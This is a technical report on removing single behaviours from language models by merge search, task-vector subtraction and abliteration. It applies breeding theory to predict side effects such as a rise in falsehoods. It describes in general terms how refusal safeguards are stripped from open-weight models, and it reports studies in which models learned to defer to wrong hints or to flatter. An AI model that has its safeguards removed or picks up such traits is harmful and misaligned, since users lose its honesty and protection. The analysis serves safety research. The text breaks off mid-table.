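# Correlated side effects when selecting merged models to remove one unwanted behavior

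## How people search over model weights to remove one behavior

Model merging and weight editing change how a language model behaves without further training. Hobbyists and researchers use both to remove a single unwanted trait, most often a model's refusals or its tendency to steer everything toward a cheerful ending. They make many altered versions of a model, measure how strongly each one shows the trait, and keep the version that shows it least. Other behaviors tend to change as well. Animal and plant breeders have long had a theory of this effect, which they call correlated response, in which selecting on one trait also changes others.

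In this report, the target trait is the behavior the search is meant to remove, and a side effect is a change in any other behavior. The candidate pool is the set of merged or edited models to choose from.

### Weights and task vectors

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It does this through a long series of layers, using numbers called weights. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) compares the weights to "knobs and dials in a machine", though a model has several billion of them and none is labeled. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, which adjusts them over an enormous body of text until the model predicts well. Fine-tuning then adjusts them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as polite conversations or worked math problems. Models mostly learn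 to refuse requests during fine-tuning. When a developer publishes the weights, as makers of open-weight models do, anyone with suitable hardware can change them.

Fine-tuning usually changes a pretrained model's weights only a little. If θ₀ is the full list of weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ is the list after, the difference τ = θ₁ − θ₀ is called a task vector. Adding τ to the pretrained weights reproduces the fine-tuned model, adding half of τ moves the weights halfway there, and subtracting τ moves them in the opposite direction.

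Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced task vectors in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* and used them early on to remove a behavior. To make GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, produce less toxic text, they fine-tuned it on highly toxic internet comments until 57% of its outputs counted as toxic, then subtracted a scaled version of the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8% in a test of a thousand samples. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction. To check for damage, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which is lower the better a model predicts the text. It rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. This suggests the model stayed fluent, but it is a single control, and a model could become much blunter or more gullible without predicting encyclopedia articles any worse.

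Song and Zheng (2026) warn in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that subtracting too much of a task vector can degrade general abilities well beyond the target behavior, and that the effect may differ across demographic groups.

### How a merge is computed

A merge is a model whose weights come from a calculation on the weights of two or more parent models. The simplest calculation is a weighted average:

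θ′ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the first parent's share. If a particular weight is 0.40 in the first parent and 0.10 in the second, and λ is 0.25, the merge gets 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.175. The same sum runs for every weight in the model. Task arithmetic starts from the common ancestor instead and adds a chosen amount of each parent's task vector:

θ′ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

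Most other recipes fix problems with these two. SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) moves from one parent to the other along an arc, because a straight-line average tends to shrink the overall size of the weights. TIES drops the smallest changes in each task vector, picks the dominant sign for each weight, and averages only the changes that agree with it. DARE deletes a random share of each task vector and scales up the rest to compensate.

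None of this works on arbitrary models. The parents need the same architecture, and in practice they need the same pretrained ancestor. Two networks that started from different random weights may do the same job with their internal units in a completely different order, and averaging them mixes parts that have nothing to do with each other. Descendants of one ancestor keep the order, and they also stay close together. Song and Zheng give a bound that shows why closeness helps. Loss is a model's average prediction error, and the loss of a half-and-half merge exceeds the average of its parents' losses by at most

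(L/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L measures how sharply the loss can curve and the last term is the squared distance between the parents. Halve the distance and the worst-case penalty drops to a quarter. The bound concerns loss, though, which is an average over everything the model does. It puts no limit on how far any one behavior can move.

### The search loop

Merging formulas don't specify how much of each parent to use, whether to use the same proportions in every layer, or which weight changes to discard. Nobody can work out in advance which choices will give the best model, so people try many. They generate candidates by varying the proportions or the treatment of layers, or by adding small random perturbations. They score every candidate, keep the best, and often use those as parents for another round.

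Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, automated this to build a model that could do math in Japanese. They merged one Japanese model and two English math models, all descended from Mistral-7B. Each parent had two adjustable numbers, its weight in the merge and the fraction of its task vector kept after thinning, so the search adjusted six numbers in total. An optimization program proposed values, built the merge, scored it on 1,069 math problems in Japanese, and used the score to choose the next values. After a thousand trials, the researchers kept the highest-scoring model.

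On 250 fresh problems, the winner got 52.0% right, against 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0% for its parents. Merging the same parents by the same method with standard, unoptimized values gave 35.2%, so a good part of the gain came from the search. The search set billions of weights through six numbers, so any two candidates differed in far more than arithmetic. The merge's average on a set of general Japanese tests went up, but on one of them, JNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 65.7, against 72.1 for the Japanese parent. The math parents had scored 42.7 and 51.8, so this drop looks like ordinary inheritance from weaker parents.

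The second round is harder to explain that way. Akiba and colleagues put the merged model back into the pool and combined it with its Japanese parent again, this time by chaining layers from the two models. The math score rose slightly to 55.2%, but the general Japanese average fell from 70.5 to 66.2, and JNLI fell to 50.3, well below the scores of both models that went into the combination. This is only one winning model, and splicing layers is a rougher operation than averaging weights, so the result doesn't establish a general rate of damage. Still, the search scored candidates only on math, and it kept one that was worse at general Japanese tasks.

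Scoring takes the most computation because every candidate has to answer the test questions; *Model Merging* (2026) identifies the same bottleneck. *MERGE3* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the thousand-trial search would take more than a month on one high-end consumer graphics card. It cut the computation needed for scoring fifty-fold by testing candidates on a small random sample of the questions and estimating their performance on the rest with item response theory, a statistical method used to design exams such as the SAT. Its search follows a nearly standard evolutionary loop, which scores the pool, selects parents, mutates them, crosses them to produce offspring, and scores again. Merging was already popular by then, and *MERGE3* counted around 30% of the models on a widely used public leaderboard as merges. Faster scoring makes the evolutionary version practical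 for hobbyists too, but a score from a few dozen questions is usually noisier than one from a thousand, so keeping the top-scoring model means selecting partly for luck.

The loop can also run across a whole community, with one person's merge serving as the next person's parent. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, call this cycle selection, merge and recycle, and write it as

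Mₜ₊₁ = merge(select(Pₜ))

where Pₜ is the pool at round t and the new model Mₜ₊₁ goes back into it. They ran a controlled version with three descendants of Mistral-7B, keeping the models with the best average on three tests and merging them in pairs. The best parent averaged 66.28. The best merge reached 66.84 in the first generation and 68.72 in the second, and then progress stopped, with 68.59 and 68.53 in the next two. By that point the pool consisted largely of near copies. Hu and colleagues measure "kinship" as the similarity of two models' task vectors, and the kinship behind the best merge had gone from 0.05 in the first generation to 0.94 in the fourth. They compare the stall to inbreeding. Bringing in a less related partner got the average to 69.13 by the fifth generation, a gain of about 0.4 points over the plain search.

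A behavior can evidently get worse even when it counts toward selection, as long as something else in the average score improves more. A simple average of the three parents scored 56.37 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The model selected by the search scored only 50.94, even though TruthfulQA was part of the selection score, because its gain in math, from 68.54 to 75.13, more than offset the loss.

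### Refusals and forced positivity

All of these searches were meant to increase some ability. To remove a behavior, people can run the same loop with the score reversed, so that it selects the candidate with the fewest refusals, or the one least likely to make a grim story more cheerful.

Refusals are fairly uncommon in everyday use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 2.3% to 4.3% for Beam, an open-weight model, and two comparable models, each tested on 100,000 real user prompts. The prompts came from a collection with toxic material filtered out, so most were presumably harmless. At those rates, someone who sends fifty prompts a day would get one or two refusals.

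People seem to dislike the way models refuse as much as the refusal itself. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the refusals by the reason given. Refusals from most models gave ethical reasons rather than citing the model's own rules or limits, and an ethical reason puts the fault on the person asking. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which users found curt denials frustrating, and they warn that moralizing can leave people feeling shamed. Other objections are political. One developer of refusal-removal software complained in the Michigan Public story that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable.

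Some users want help with crimes. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers 1,643 applications that use models without guardrails and classifies a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. It also counts 3,471 original models of this kind and 547 merges published between January 2024 and early March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

Forced positivity is harder to count. It includes happy endings nobody requested, villains who turn out to be nice, and morals tacked on to stories. A writer in the study *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023) told GPT-3.5 that it had produced "a very moralistic and optimistic outcome" and asked for something cynical. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) found that the hero's fortunes steadily decline in 14.6% of human stories and 1.3% of GPT-4's.

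Newer models have the same problem. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a range of leading models play 800 fictional characters and used another language model to grade how faithfully they did so. The average grade fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop was between flawed but well-meaning characters (3.14) and egoists (2.71), which suggests that models already have difficulty portraying ordinary selfishness. More explicit instructions help only partly. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), three models still could not fully play malicious personas after the researchers rewrote the personas to be openly antisocial.

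In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, Li, Qu and Chang (2026) studied one model with 24 writing prompts and found unrequested moralizing in a quarter of the sessions. It was more frequent with harmless subjects such as making breakfast than with serial killers. Li, Qu and Chang argue that an overly polite or moralizing partner becomes stifling for people who write fiction for adults. If a better prompt doesn't stop the moralizing, the next option is to remove it by changing the weights, and some hobbyists have fine-tuned models for this purpose.

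### Editing a single model

Merging requires more than one model, but people can also edit a single model directly. As a model processes text, it passes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, from layer to layer. The activations for requests it refuses differ from those for requests it answers along a particular direction, called the refusal direction. Abliteration edits the weights so that the model's layers can no longer add anything to the activations along that direction. Steering adds or removes a direction in the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. Michigan Public put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

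Automated versions of abliteration are searches too. They look for an edit that leaves few refusals and a low KL divergence from the original model, as Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, describes. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the edited model's output probabilities differ from the original's on a given set of prompts. For original probabilities P and edited probabilities Q, the formula is

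KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

with the sum running over every possible next word i. Suppose there are only two possible next words, "yes" and "no", to which the original model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The edited model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or 0.106 − 0.069, which is about 0.037. If the edit had pushed the model all the way to even odds, the figure would be 0.368, ten times as large. Identical probabilities give zero.

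This makes KL divergence a sensible guard against damaging the model, but the result depends on which prompts are in the set, and people usually report an average. Suppose the even-odds case above occurs on one prompt in a hundred and the other ninety-nine do not change. The average is then 0.0037, a tenth of the figure for the mild shift from 0.9 to 0.8, even though the model is now equally likely to give either answer to that one prompt. If the prompt is not in the set, the measurement misses the change.

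Such a search scores each candidate by its count of refusals and perhaps also by a divergence on some harmless prompts. Neither number measures other behaviors, such as how readily a candidate flatters its user or whether it admits that it does not know something. Those behaviors also vary across the candidate pool, and the search keeps only the candidate with the best score. This leaves open how the selection affects behaviors that the score does not measure.

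## Correlated response: how selecting on one trait moves another

Charles Darwin wrote that anyone who keeps selecting animals for some peculiarity "will almost certainly modify unintentionally other parts of the structure", and he called the laws behind this mysterious. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails, as Soubki, Tan and Cranmer recount in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026).

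In the twentieth century, geneticists derived formulas for the expected size of such changes. The formulas use only a few quantities, and each has a counterpart in a pool of merged models.

### The breeder's equation

Suppose a farmer breeds only from the cows whose milk has the most protein. Their daughters' milk will usually have more protein than the old herd's average but less than their mothers', because some of the mothers' advantage came from feed or luck, which daughters don't inherit. The breeder's equation puts a number on this:

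R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the herd. R, the response, is how far the next generation's average ends up from the old herd's. The heritability h² is the share of the variance in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation, or SD.)

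In an exercise from Orive (2018), a dairy herd's milk averages 3.3% protein, and protein content has a heritability of 0.70. The cows chosen for breeding average 0.675 percentage points above the herd. The response is 0.70 × 0.675, or about 0.47 points, so the next generation should average around 3.77%.

In a search over models, candidate models take the place of animals, and repeatability takes the place of heritability. Repeatability is the share of variance in a measured score that comes from real differences between candidates rather than noise. The equation applies without any breeding because the winning model's weights stay the same from one test to the next, so all of its real advantage carries over and only the luck disappears. The response is the winner's true lead over the pool average.

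Much of the luck comes from using a limited number of test prompts. If a model refuses about half of all such prompts, its measured refusal rate has a noise SD of about 4.5 points on 125 random prompts and about 11 points on 20. A developer can estimate repeatability by scoring every candidate twice, on different prompts, and correlating the two sets of scores.

### The correlated response formula

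Cows whose milk is high in protein also tend to give milk high in fat, so the farmer in the exercise will change the fat content too. The expected change in an unselected trait Y, when selection acts on trait X, is

CR_Y = i · h_X · r · σ_Y

| Symbol | In a herd | In a candidate pool |
|---|---|---|
| i | Selection intensity: the chosen parents' lead in X, in measured SDs | The winner's measured lead on the target trait, in measured SDs |
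| h_X | Square root of the heritability of X | Square root of the score's repeatability |
| r | Genetic correlation between X and Y | Trait correlation: how closely the true values vary together |
| σ_Y | SD of the inherited values of Y | SD of the candidates' true values of Y |

The formula follows from fitting a straight line to true Y against measured X across the herd. The line's slope is the covariance of the true values of X and Y divided by the variance of measured X. Multiplying the slope by the selection differential gives the expected change in Y. The covariance equals r times the two true SDs, and the selection differential equals i times the measured SD of X. The product simplifies to i times r times h_X times the true SD of Y, where h_X is the true SD of X divided by its measured SD.

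For the dairy herd, the intensity is 1.5 and h_X is 0.84. Orive gives a genetic correlation of 0.55, and the inherited part of fat content has an SD of about 0.50 percentage points. Multiplying these four numbers gives about 0.35 percentage points, so fat should rise from 3.4% to about 3.75%, even though the farmer did not select for it.

A strong enough correlation can prevent two traits from changing separately. Grabowski (2016) discusses this for brain and body size in human ancestors, where the geneticist Russell Lande had proposed in 1979 that changes in one led to changes in the other. In a pool of models, a correlation close to 1 would mean that hardly any candidates have both few refusals and an unchanged side trait.

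### A pool of 200 merges

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that someone makes 200 merges to get rid of refusals. They score each merge on refusal reduction, which is the original model's refusal rate on test prompts minus the merge's, in percentage points. Across the pool, this score has a measured SD of 10 points and a repeatability of 0.8. The merges also differ in their readiness to assert falsehoods, the share of test questions on which they state something untrue, but nobody measures this during the search. This second trait has a true SD of 4 points and a trait correlation of 0.5 with refusal reduction.

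The highest of 200 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.75 SDs above the mean, so the top merge's measured lead over the pool is about 27.5 points. Its true lead is 0.8 × 27.5, or about 22 points. The other 5.5 points or so were luck, because picking the highest of 200 scores favors merges that happened to test well. Those points will vanish when someone retests the merge on fresh prompts, even though the merge hasn't gotten worse.

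For falsehoods the expected rise is

2.75 × √0.8 × 0.5 × 4 ≈ 4.9 points

That is an average over many such searches, and any single winner can differ from it. With the winner's refusal score known, its falsehood rate still has a leftover SD of

4 × √(1 − 0.5² × 0.8) ≈ 3.6 points

The expected rise is about 1.4 residual standard deviations, so roughly one such pick in twelve shows no rise. Finding that a single winner is as truthful as the rest of the pool is therefore fairly weak evidence about whether the two traits correlate. The table gives the same calculation for other trait correlations.

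| Trait correlation | Expected rise in falsehoods | Leftover SD | Chance of no rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 4.0 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 points | 3.9 | About 1 in 3 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 points | 3.6 | About 1 in 12 |
| 0.8 | 7.9 points | 2.8 | Less than 1 in 100 |

Selecting from more merges makes the side effect larger. The expected rise in the falsehood rate would be 3.3 points with 20 merges and 5.8 with 1,000. A noisier test shrinks the side effect, but only because it also shrinks the true reduction in refusals. However noisy the score, the falsehood rate in this pool rises on average by 0.22 points for each point of refusals actually removed (4.9 divided by 22).

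The formula compares the winner with the pool average, not with the original model. If merging by itself had already made the average candidate 2 points more prone to falsehoods, the winner would be about 7 points worse than the original model, and selection theory would explain only 4.9 of those points.

### Many traits at once

A model has far more than two behaviors. Lande's 1979 equation handles any number of them together:

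Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the change in each trait's average. G is the genetic covariance matrix, with each trait's inherited variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of traits elsewhere. β lists each trait's selection gradient, which measures how strongly selection favors that trait when the other traits stay fixed.

For the 200 merges, the true variance of refusal reduction is 80 (0.8 × 10²), the true variance of falsehoods is 16, and their covariance is 0.5 × 8.94 × 4, or 17.9. The gradient on refusal reduction is the measured lead divided by the measured variance, 27.5/100 = 0.275. The gradient on falsehoods is zero, because the search never scored them. The multiplication goes as follows:

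- refusal reduction: 80 × 0.275 + 17.9 × 0 = 22
- falsehoods: 17.9 × 0.275 + 16 × 0 = 4.9

The answers match the earlier ones. Each additional behavior adds a row and a column to the matrix. Flattery would fall by 2.75 points if its covariance with refusal reduction were −10, so side effects can also be welcome.

When several traits are correlated, it is easy to misread which ones selection favored. Lande and Stevan Arnold showed this in 1983 with data on insects. Insects with a large thorax were more likely to survive, other things being equal, yet the survivors' thoraxes were if anything smaller than average, because selection strongly favored short wings and insects with short wings tended to have small thoraxes. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) compare Lande's equation with a simpler one that uses only the genetic covariance between a trait and fitness. They point out that the simpler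 equation cannot separate direct selection on a trait from indirect selection through correlated traits. Lande's equation can, but only for the traits that were measured.

People who search over models are better placed than biologists here because they wrote the score themselves and so know β, but they don't know G. To estimate it, they would have to test a decent sample of the pool on every behavior they care about, and the estimate would omit any behavior that nobody thought to test.

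### The Price equation

The correlated response formula assumes a straight-line relation between traits. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, makes no such assumption. It applies to any population whose members become more or less common, and the breeder's equation is a special case of it:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

T is the average level of a trait in the population, and s is one member's score on it. ω is the factor by which that member's share of the population grows or shrinks, and Δs is any change in that member's score. E is the average over the old population. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when members with a high ω tend to have a high s.

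The proof starts from the new average, which is E[ω(s + Δs)] because multiplying by ω turns the old shares into the new ones. Subtracting the old average leaves E[ωs] − E[s] + E[ωΔs]. Shares sum to 1, so ω averages 1, which makes E[ωs] − E[s] the covariance of ω and s.

Among the 200 merges, the winner's share goes from 1/200 to 1, so its ω is 200, and every other merge has an ω of zero. The covariance is then the winner's falsehood score minus the pool average. This is certainly true, but it can't be used as a forecast, because calculating it requires the winner's falsehood score. The correlated response formula can make a forecast only because it assumes more, and those extra assumptions can make it wrong. The second term, E[ωΔs], is zero as long as people use the winner as it is. It matters when the winner becomes a parent of further merges that don't resemble it.

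The equation also covers training, if the population is the set of answers a model might give. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model rewards some of the model's answers, and training makes those answers more likely. Suppose a model gives four answers with equal probability, and two of them are flattering. A training step raises the probability of each flattering answer from 25% to 30% and lowers each of the others to 20%, so ω is 1.2 for the flattering answers and 0.8 for the others. The covariance between ω and flattery is 0.1, which matches the rise in flattery from 50% to 60% of answers. This happens even if the reward was for correctness and the flattering answers happened to be correct more often.

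Soubki and colleagues tested this on behavior that the reward did not target. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on four-option multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. They varied how often the hints were correct, from 10% to 90%, and trained a control group with no hints. Then they measured whether changing an incorrect hint changed the model's answer.

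The model did not learn to follow hints when it was given none, or when they were right 10% or 25% of the time, the latter being no better than guessing among four options. At 50%, one of three training runs learned to follow nearly every incorrect hint, and at 75% and 90%, two of three did. The covariance calculated from successive versions of the model matched the measured change to within 0.016 in every condition, averaged over runs. Training never directly rewarded deference, but deference spread in some of the runs in which deferring tended to produce correct answers.

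Soubki and colleagues also tracked features inside a second model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, during training on math word problems. A feature here is a pattern in the activations that a separate tool, a sparse autoencoder, has picked out. Before training, they chose five features that correlated positively with reward, five that correlated negatively, and five with almost no correlation. Over 20 training steps, the positive group generally rose and the negative group generally fell, mostly in the first three to five steps, while the neutral group stayed near where it began. This result is more useful than the close match on hints because the correlations were measured before training and indicated which way each feature would move, though not how far. Soubki and colleagues describe the Price equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them.

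Ordinary training by gradient descent has a version of the same result. At each step, training changes every weight a little in whichever direction reduces the loss. If x is any behavior that varies smoothly with the weights, one small step changes it by about

Δx ≈ −η ∇x · ∇L

where η is the step size, ∇L lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and ∇x lists the same for the behavior. The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. When the weight changes that lower the loss also tend to raise x, the behavior increases, whether or not anyone wanted it to. Steven Frank generalizes this in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), which derives natural selection and stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, as special cases of one process.

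Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, studies what drives such changes. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which the researchers checked in several reinforcement learning setups. They want to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can deal with the cause. The paper covers pressures that arise in training, whereas a merge search applies pressure through the choice of candidates.

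### Forecasting several rounds of selection

An experiment on what its author calls value dynamics came closer to the breeder's equation because it made forecasts. The author, a participant in a five-week research program run by the AI safety organization BlueDot, fine-tuned versions of two models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to hold a particular value, either a preference for risky gambles or an inclination toward insecure code. In each round of the experiment, the model wrote six candidate answers per prompt, a judge compared each one with an alternative and kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. Separate prompts then measured the value again. For the gambling models, the measure was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For the insecure-code models, it was how insecure the model's description of its own coding habits was, on a scale from 0 to 1.

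The forecast multiplied spread (the standard deviation of the value among the six candidates) by agreement (the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value) to predict the gap in the value between the kept answers and the whole set. This is the breeders' selection differential without the selection intensity. Keeping the best two of six gives an intensity of about 0.95, which is presumably why leaving it out did little harm.

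Over 367 rounds, spread times agreement accounted for four fifths of the variance in the actual gaps (R² = 0.80). Training then moved the model to roughly the average of the answers the judge had kept. Predicting exactly that average, which in breeding terms means setting heritability to 1, gave a typical error of 0.081 in the next round's value, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change.

Long-range forecasts beat the same baseline by a wider margin. Applying the rule repeatedly, with the first round's measurements held fixed, gave an average error of 0.118 in the predicted final value, compared with 0.431 when assuming no change. The error grew slowly, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead, because most of the movement happened early. The author also built a version with random noise in the measurements, the judge's choices and the training. Its 80% prediction bands contained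 89% of the final values, so they were slightly too wide.

Two interventions worked as the theory would suggest. One set of candidates had become so uniform that the value had stopped changing. Adding answers from the original model restored the variation and let the judge's choices change the value again. In another run, the value had climbed nearly to the top of the scale, and replacing the judge with a rule that always selected the least risky answer made it fall. The author tried each intervention only once.

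This is good evidence that selection theory can predict what happens to a model over several rounds, at least for small models and short loops. But the experiment measured only the value under selection, so it tested the breeder's equation and not the correlated response. It also selected among answers, which the model then trained on, whereas a merge search selects among whole models.

### Whether the theory carries over to merged models

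The argument for applying the theory to a merge search has four premises:

1. The candidates differ from each other, both in the target trait and in other behaviors.
2. Differences in the target trait tend to go with differences in some of those other behaviors.
3. The scores reflect real differences, at least in part.
4. The effects of the ingredients on behavior roughly add up.

If all four hold, keeping the candidate with the fewest refusals should shift the correlated behaviors, by about the amount the formula gives.

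Variation is easy to find in a new pool. In Akiba and colleagues' search, changing a few merge settings moved the math score by many points. Variation can also run out, as it did for Hu and colleagues, and both the gains and the side effects then stop growing. Soubki and colleagues' simplest simulation is the limiting case: a trait that no answer displays cannot spread, however well it would have correlated with reward.

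There is good evidence that traits covary in general, but the correlations are hard to guess. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes an experiment in which a research group fine-tuned models toward and away from each of 24 behavioral tendencies and measured the effect on all 24. Before the group published the results, it invited outsiders to predict them. The best outside entry, from a team called Quine, reached a rank correlation of 0.36 with the real results, or 0.28 if its blank cells count as predictions of no effect. The highest possible score was about 0.85. The forecasters therefore missed a good deal of real structure, and anyone who wants the trait correlations in a pool will have to measure them. This is feasible with 200 candidates, where a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about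 0.05, but with 20 candidates the standard error is 0.17. Noise in either test also makes a correlation look weaker than it is. This evidence does not establish how strongly refusals correlate with falsehoods in a pool of merges, so the 0.5 in the example remains an assumption.

Differences in score do reflect real differences between models, at least in careful searches. Akiba and colleagues' winning merge stayed far ahead of an unoptimized merge on fresh problems, so luck can't explain most of its lead. But a refusal score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. If the test counts refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", a merge that rambles or answers a different question will score well every time. The search would then select for incoherence along with compliance, and the correlations that matter would be those between the flawed score and other traits.

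The weakest premise is additivity. If it held exactly, doubling a task vector would double its effect on every behavior, and the effects of two task vectors would sum. This is a reasonable approximation for small changes to the weights, for the same reason that a short piece of a smooth curve looks straight. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. It reports that a single dominant component of the weight changes accounts for over 99% of the gains in reasoning from reinforcement learning, and that this component develops almost linearly during training. But this result covers only one kind of training and doesn't show that the effects of two separately trained task vectors add.

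Some merges don't behave additively. Akiba and colleagues' layer-chained model did worse on one Japanese test than both of its source models. Their earlier winner easily beat all three of its parents at Japanese math, probably because the task needs both Japanese and math and no parent was good at both. Breeders have the same problem with crosses that turn out better or worse than either parent line, which is why heritability in the breeder's equation counts only additive effects.

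This problem matters less in a single round of selection, because the user keeps the winning merge whole, with its interactions intact. The formula then only requires the other behavior to rise roughly linearly with the refusal score across the pool. That relationship could still fail at the extreme, where the winner comes from. If falsehoods barely change until a model has lost nearly all its refusals and then jump, a line fitted to 200 ordinary candidates will underestimate the jump. Additivity matters much more when people use winners as parents, because the next generation can differ from both parents in ways that no table of correlations predicts.

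Another objection is that breeders select populations, while a merge search picks one model. A farmer who breeds from fifty cows gets an average over many animals, so the outcome stays near the prediction. A single merge has the whole leftover SD of 3.6 points. If twenty people ran the same search on independent pools, the average rise in falsehoods among their winners would be uncertain by only about 0.8 points, but each person's own winner would still have the full SD. I think this objection limits what the theory can predict but doesn't refute it. The formula gives only odds for a single model, but it can forecast the average across many. With thousands of edited models in circulation, even a small average shift is worth knowing about.

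Correlations also change as selection goes on. In the value dynamics experiment, most of the remaining forecast error came from drift in the judge's agreement, because training kept changing the answers it was judging. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, the drift was enough to raise some values and lower others. Even without training, selection changes the correlation among the remaining candidates. In the 200-merge example, the correlation between refusal reduction and falsehoods is 0.5 across the pool, but it should be only about 0.3 among the ten merges with the best refusal scores, because those ten hardly differ in refusals. A developer who checks for side effects only among these finalists will see a weak relation and may conclude that the search did no harm, even though the finalists already have, on average, most of the rise in falsehoods.

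## Shared mechanism and shared ancestry: two reasons traits move together

Geneticists distinguish two main reasons that traits vary together. Pleiotropy means that a single gene affects several traits. In phenylketonuria, a fault in the gene for one enzyme lets an amino acid build up, which affects both the nervous system and the skin. Linkage means that separate genes affect the traits but sit near each other on a chromosome, so offspring usually inherit them together.

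Traits can move together in merged models for either reason. Two behaviors share a mechanism when the same weights drive both. They share only an ancestry when different weights drive them but one parent model carries both changes. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes a model on chat logs in which the assistant never refuses and constantly compliments the user. The resulting model will rarely refuse and often flatter, and so will most merges that draw heavily on it, even if separate weights drive refusal and flattery.

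The remedy depends on why the traits move together. If the link comes from shared ancestry, a developer can break it by adding a parent that refuses little and doesn't flatter, or by merging in smaller pieces, for instance taking only some layers from the flattering parent. Neither step removes a shared mechanism, because all the parents inherited it from the same pretrained model.

A change in one behavior can also directly cause a change in another, which geneticists call mediated pleiotropy. A model that declines to answer a question can't get it wrong. Once it stops declining, it may make more false statements even though it has lost no knowledge and has no greater tendency to deceive. Developers can check for this by counting errors only on questions that the original model also answered.

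### How the parents shape the pool's correlations

For small changes to the weights, a short calculation separates what comes from the model and what comes from the pool. Write a candidate's weights as θ₀ + ε, where θ₀ is the common ancestor and ε lists how far the candidate differs from it in each weight. Let g_j be the gradient of trait j, which lists how much the trait changes per unit change in each weight. Then, approximately,

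t_j(θ₀ + ε) = t_j(θ₀) + g_jᵀε

where g_jᵀε is another way of writing the dot product g_j · ε. The ancestor's score t_j(θ₀) is the same for every candidate, so it adds nothing to the variation. What remains for each trait is a weighted sum of the differences in ε. The covariance of two such sums adds up the covariances of every pair of weights, each multiplied by the first trait's sensitivity to one weight and the second trait's sensitivity to the other:

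Cov(t_j, t_k) = g_jᵀ Σ g_k

Here Σ, the covariance matrix of ε, describes how the weights vary together across the pool. Repeating this calculation for every pair of traits gives G, the matrix in Lande's equation. Σ depends on how the pool was built, so the same model, with the same gradients, can show different side effects in different pools.

If a developer makes candidates by adding equal, independent noise to every weight, Σ favors no direction. The trait correlation is then the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which measures shared mechanism alone. (A related shortcut, comparing the directions of two behaviors in a model's activations, has turned out to predict side effects poorly.)

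In a merge, ε is a sum of task vectors, λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ and so on. If the amounts λ vary independently with the same variance s², the covariance becomes

Cov(t_j, t_k) = s² × [(g_j·τ₁)(g_k·τ₁) + (g_j·τ₂)(g_k·τ₂) + …]

Each g_j·τ is the effect of one full task vector on trait j, roughly the parent's score minus the ancestor's. A developer can therefore estimate the covariance from the parents' test scores without computing gradients, as long as the effects are close to linear.

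The number of parents also limits how freely traits can vary. If three parents are merged with one coefficient each, every candidate lies in a three-dimensional slice of weight space. If behaviors are treated as linear in the weights, a fourth behavior can't vary independently of three others, even when their mechanisms are separate.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights. Raising weight 1 by one unit reduces refusals by one point, and weight 2 has no effect on them, so the gradient of refusal reduction is (1, 0). If falsehoods rise by one point per unit of weight 2 and don't depend on weight 1, their gradient is (0, 1) and the two traits share no mechanism. If the gradient of falsehoods is (0.6, 0.8), weight 1 affects both traits.

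The table gives the expected rise in falsehoods for each point of refusals removed. This is the covariance of the two traits divided by the variance of refusal reduction.

| Source of variation in the pool | Falsehoods use only weight 2 | Falsehoods use both weights |
|---|---|---|
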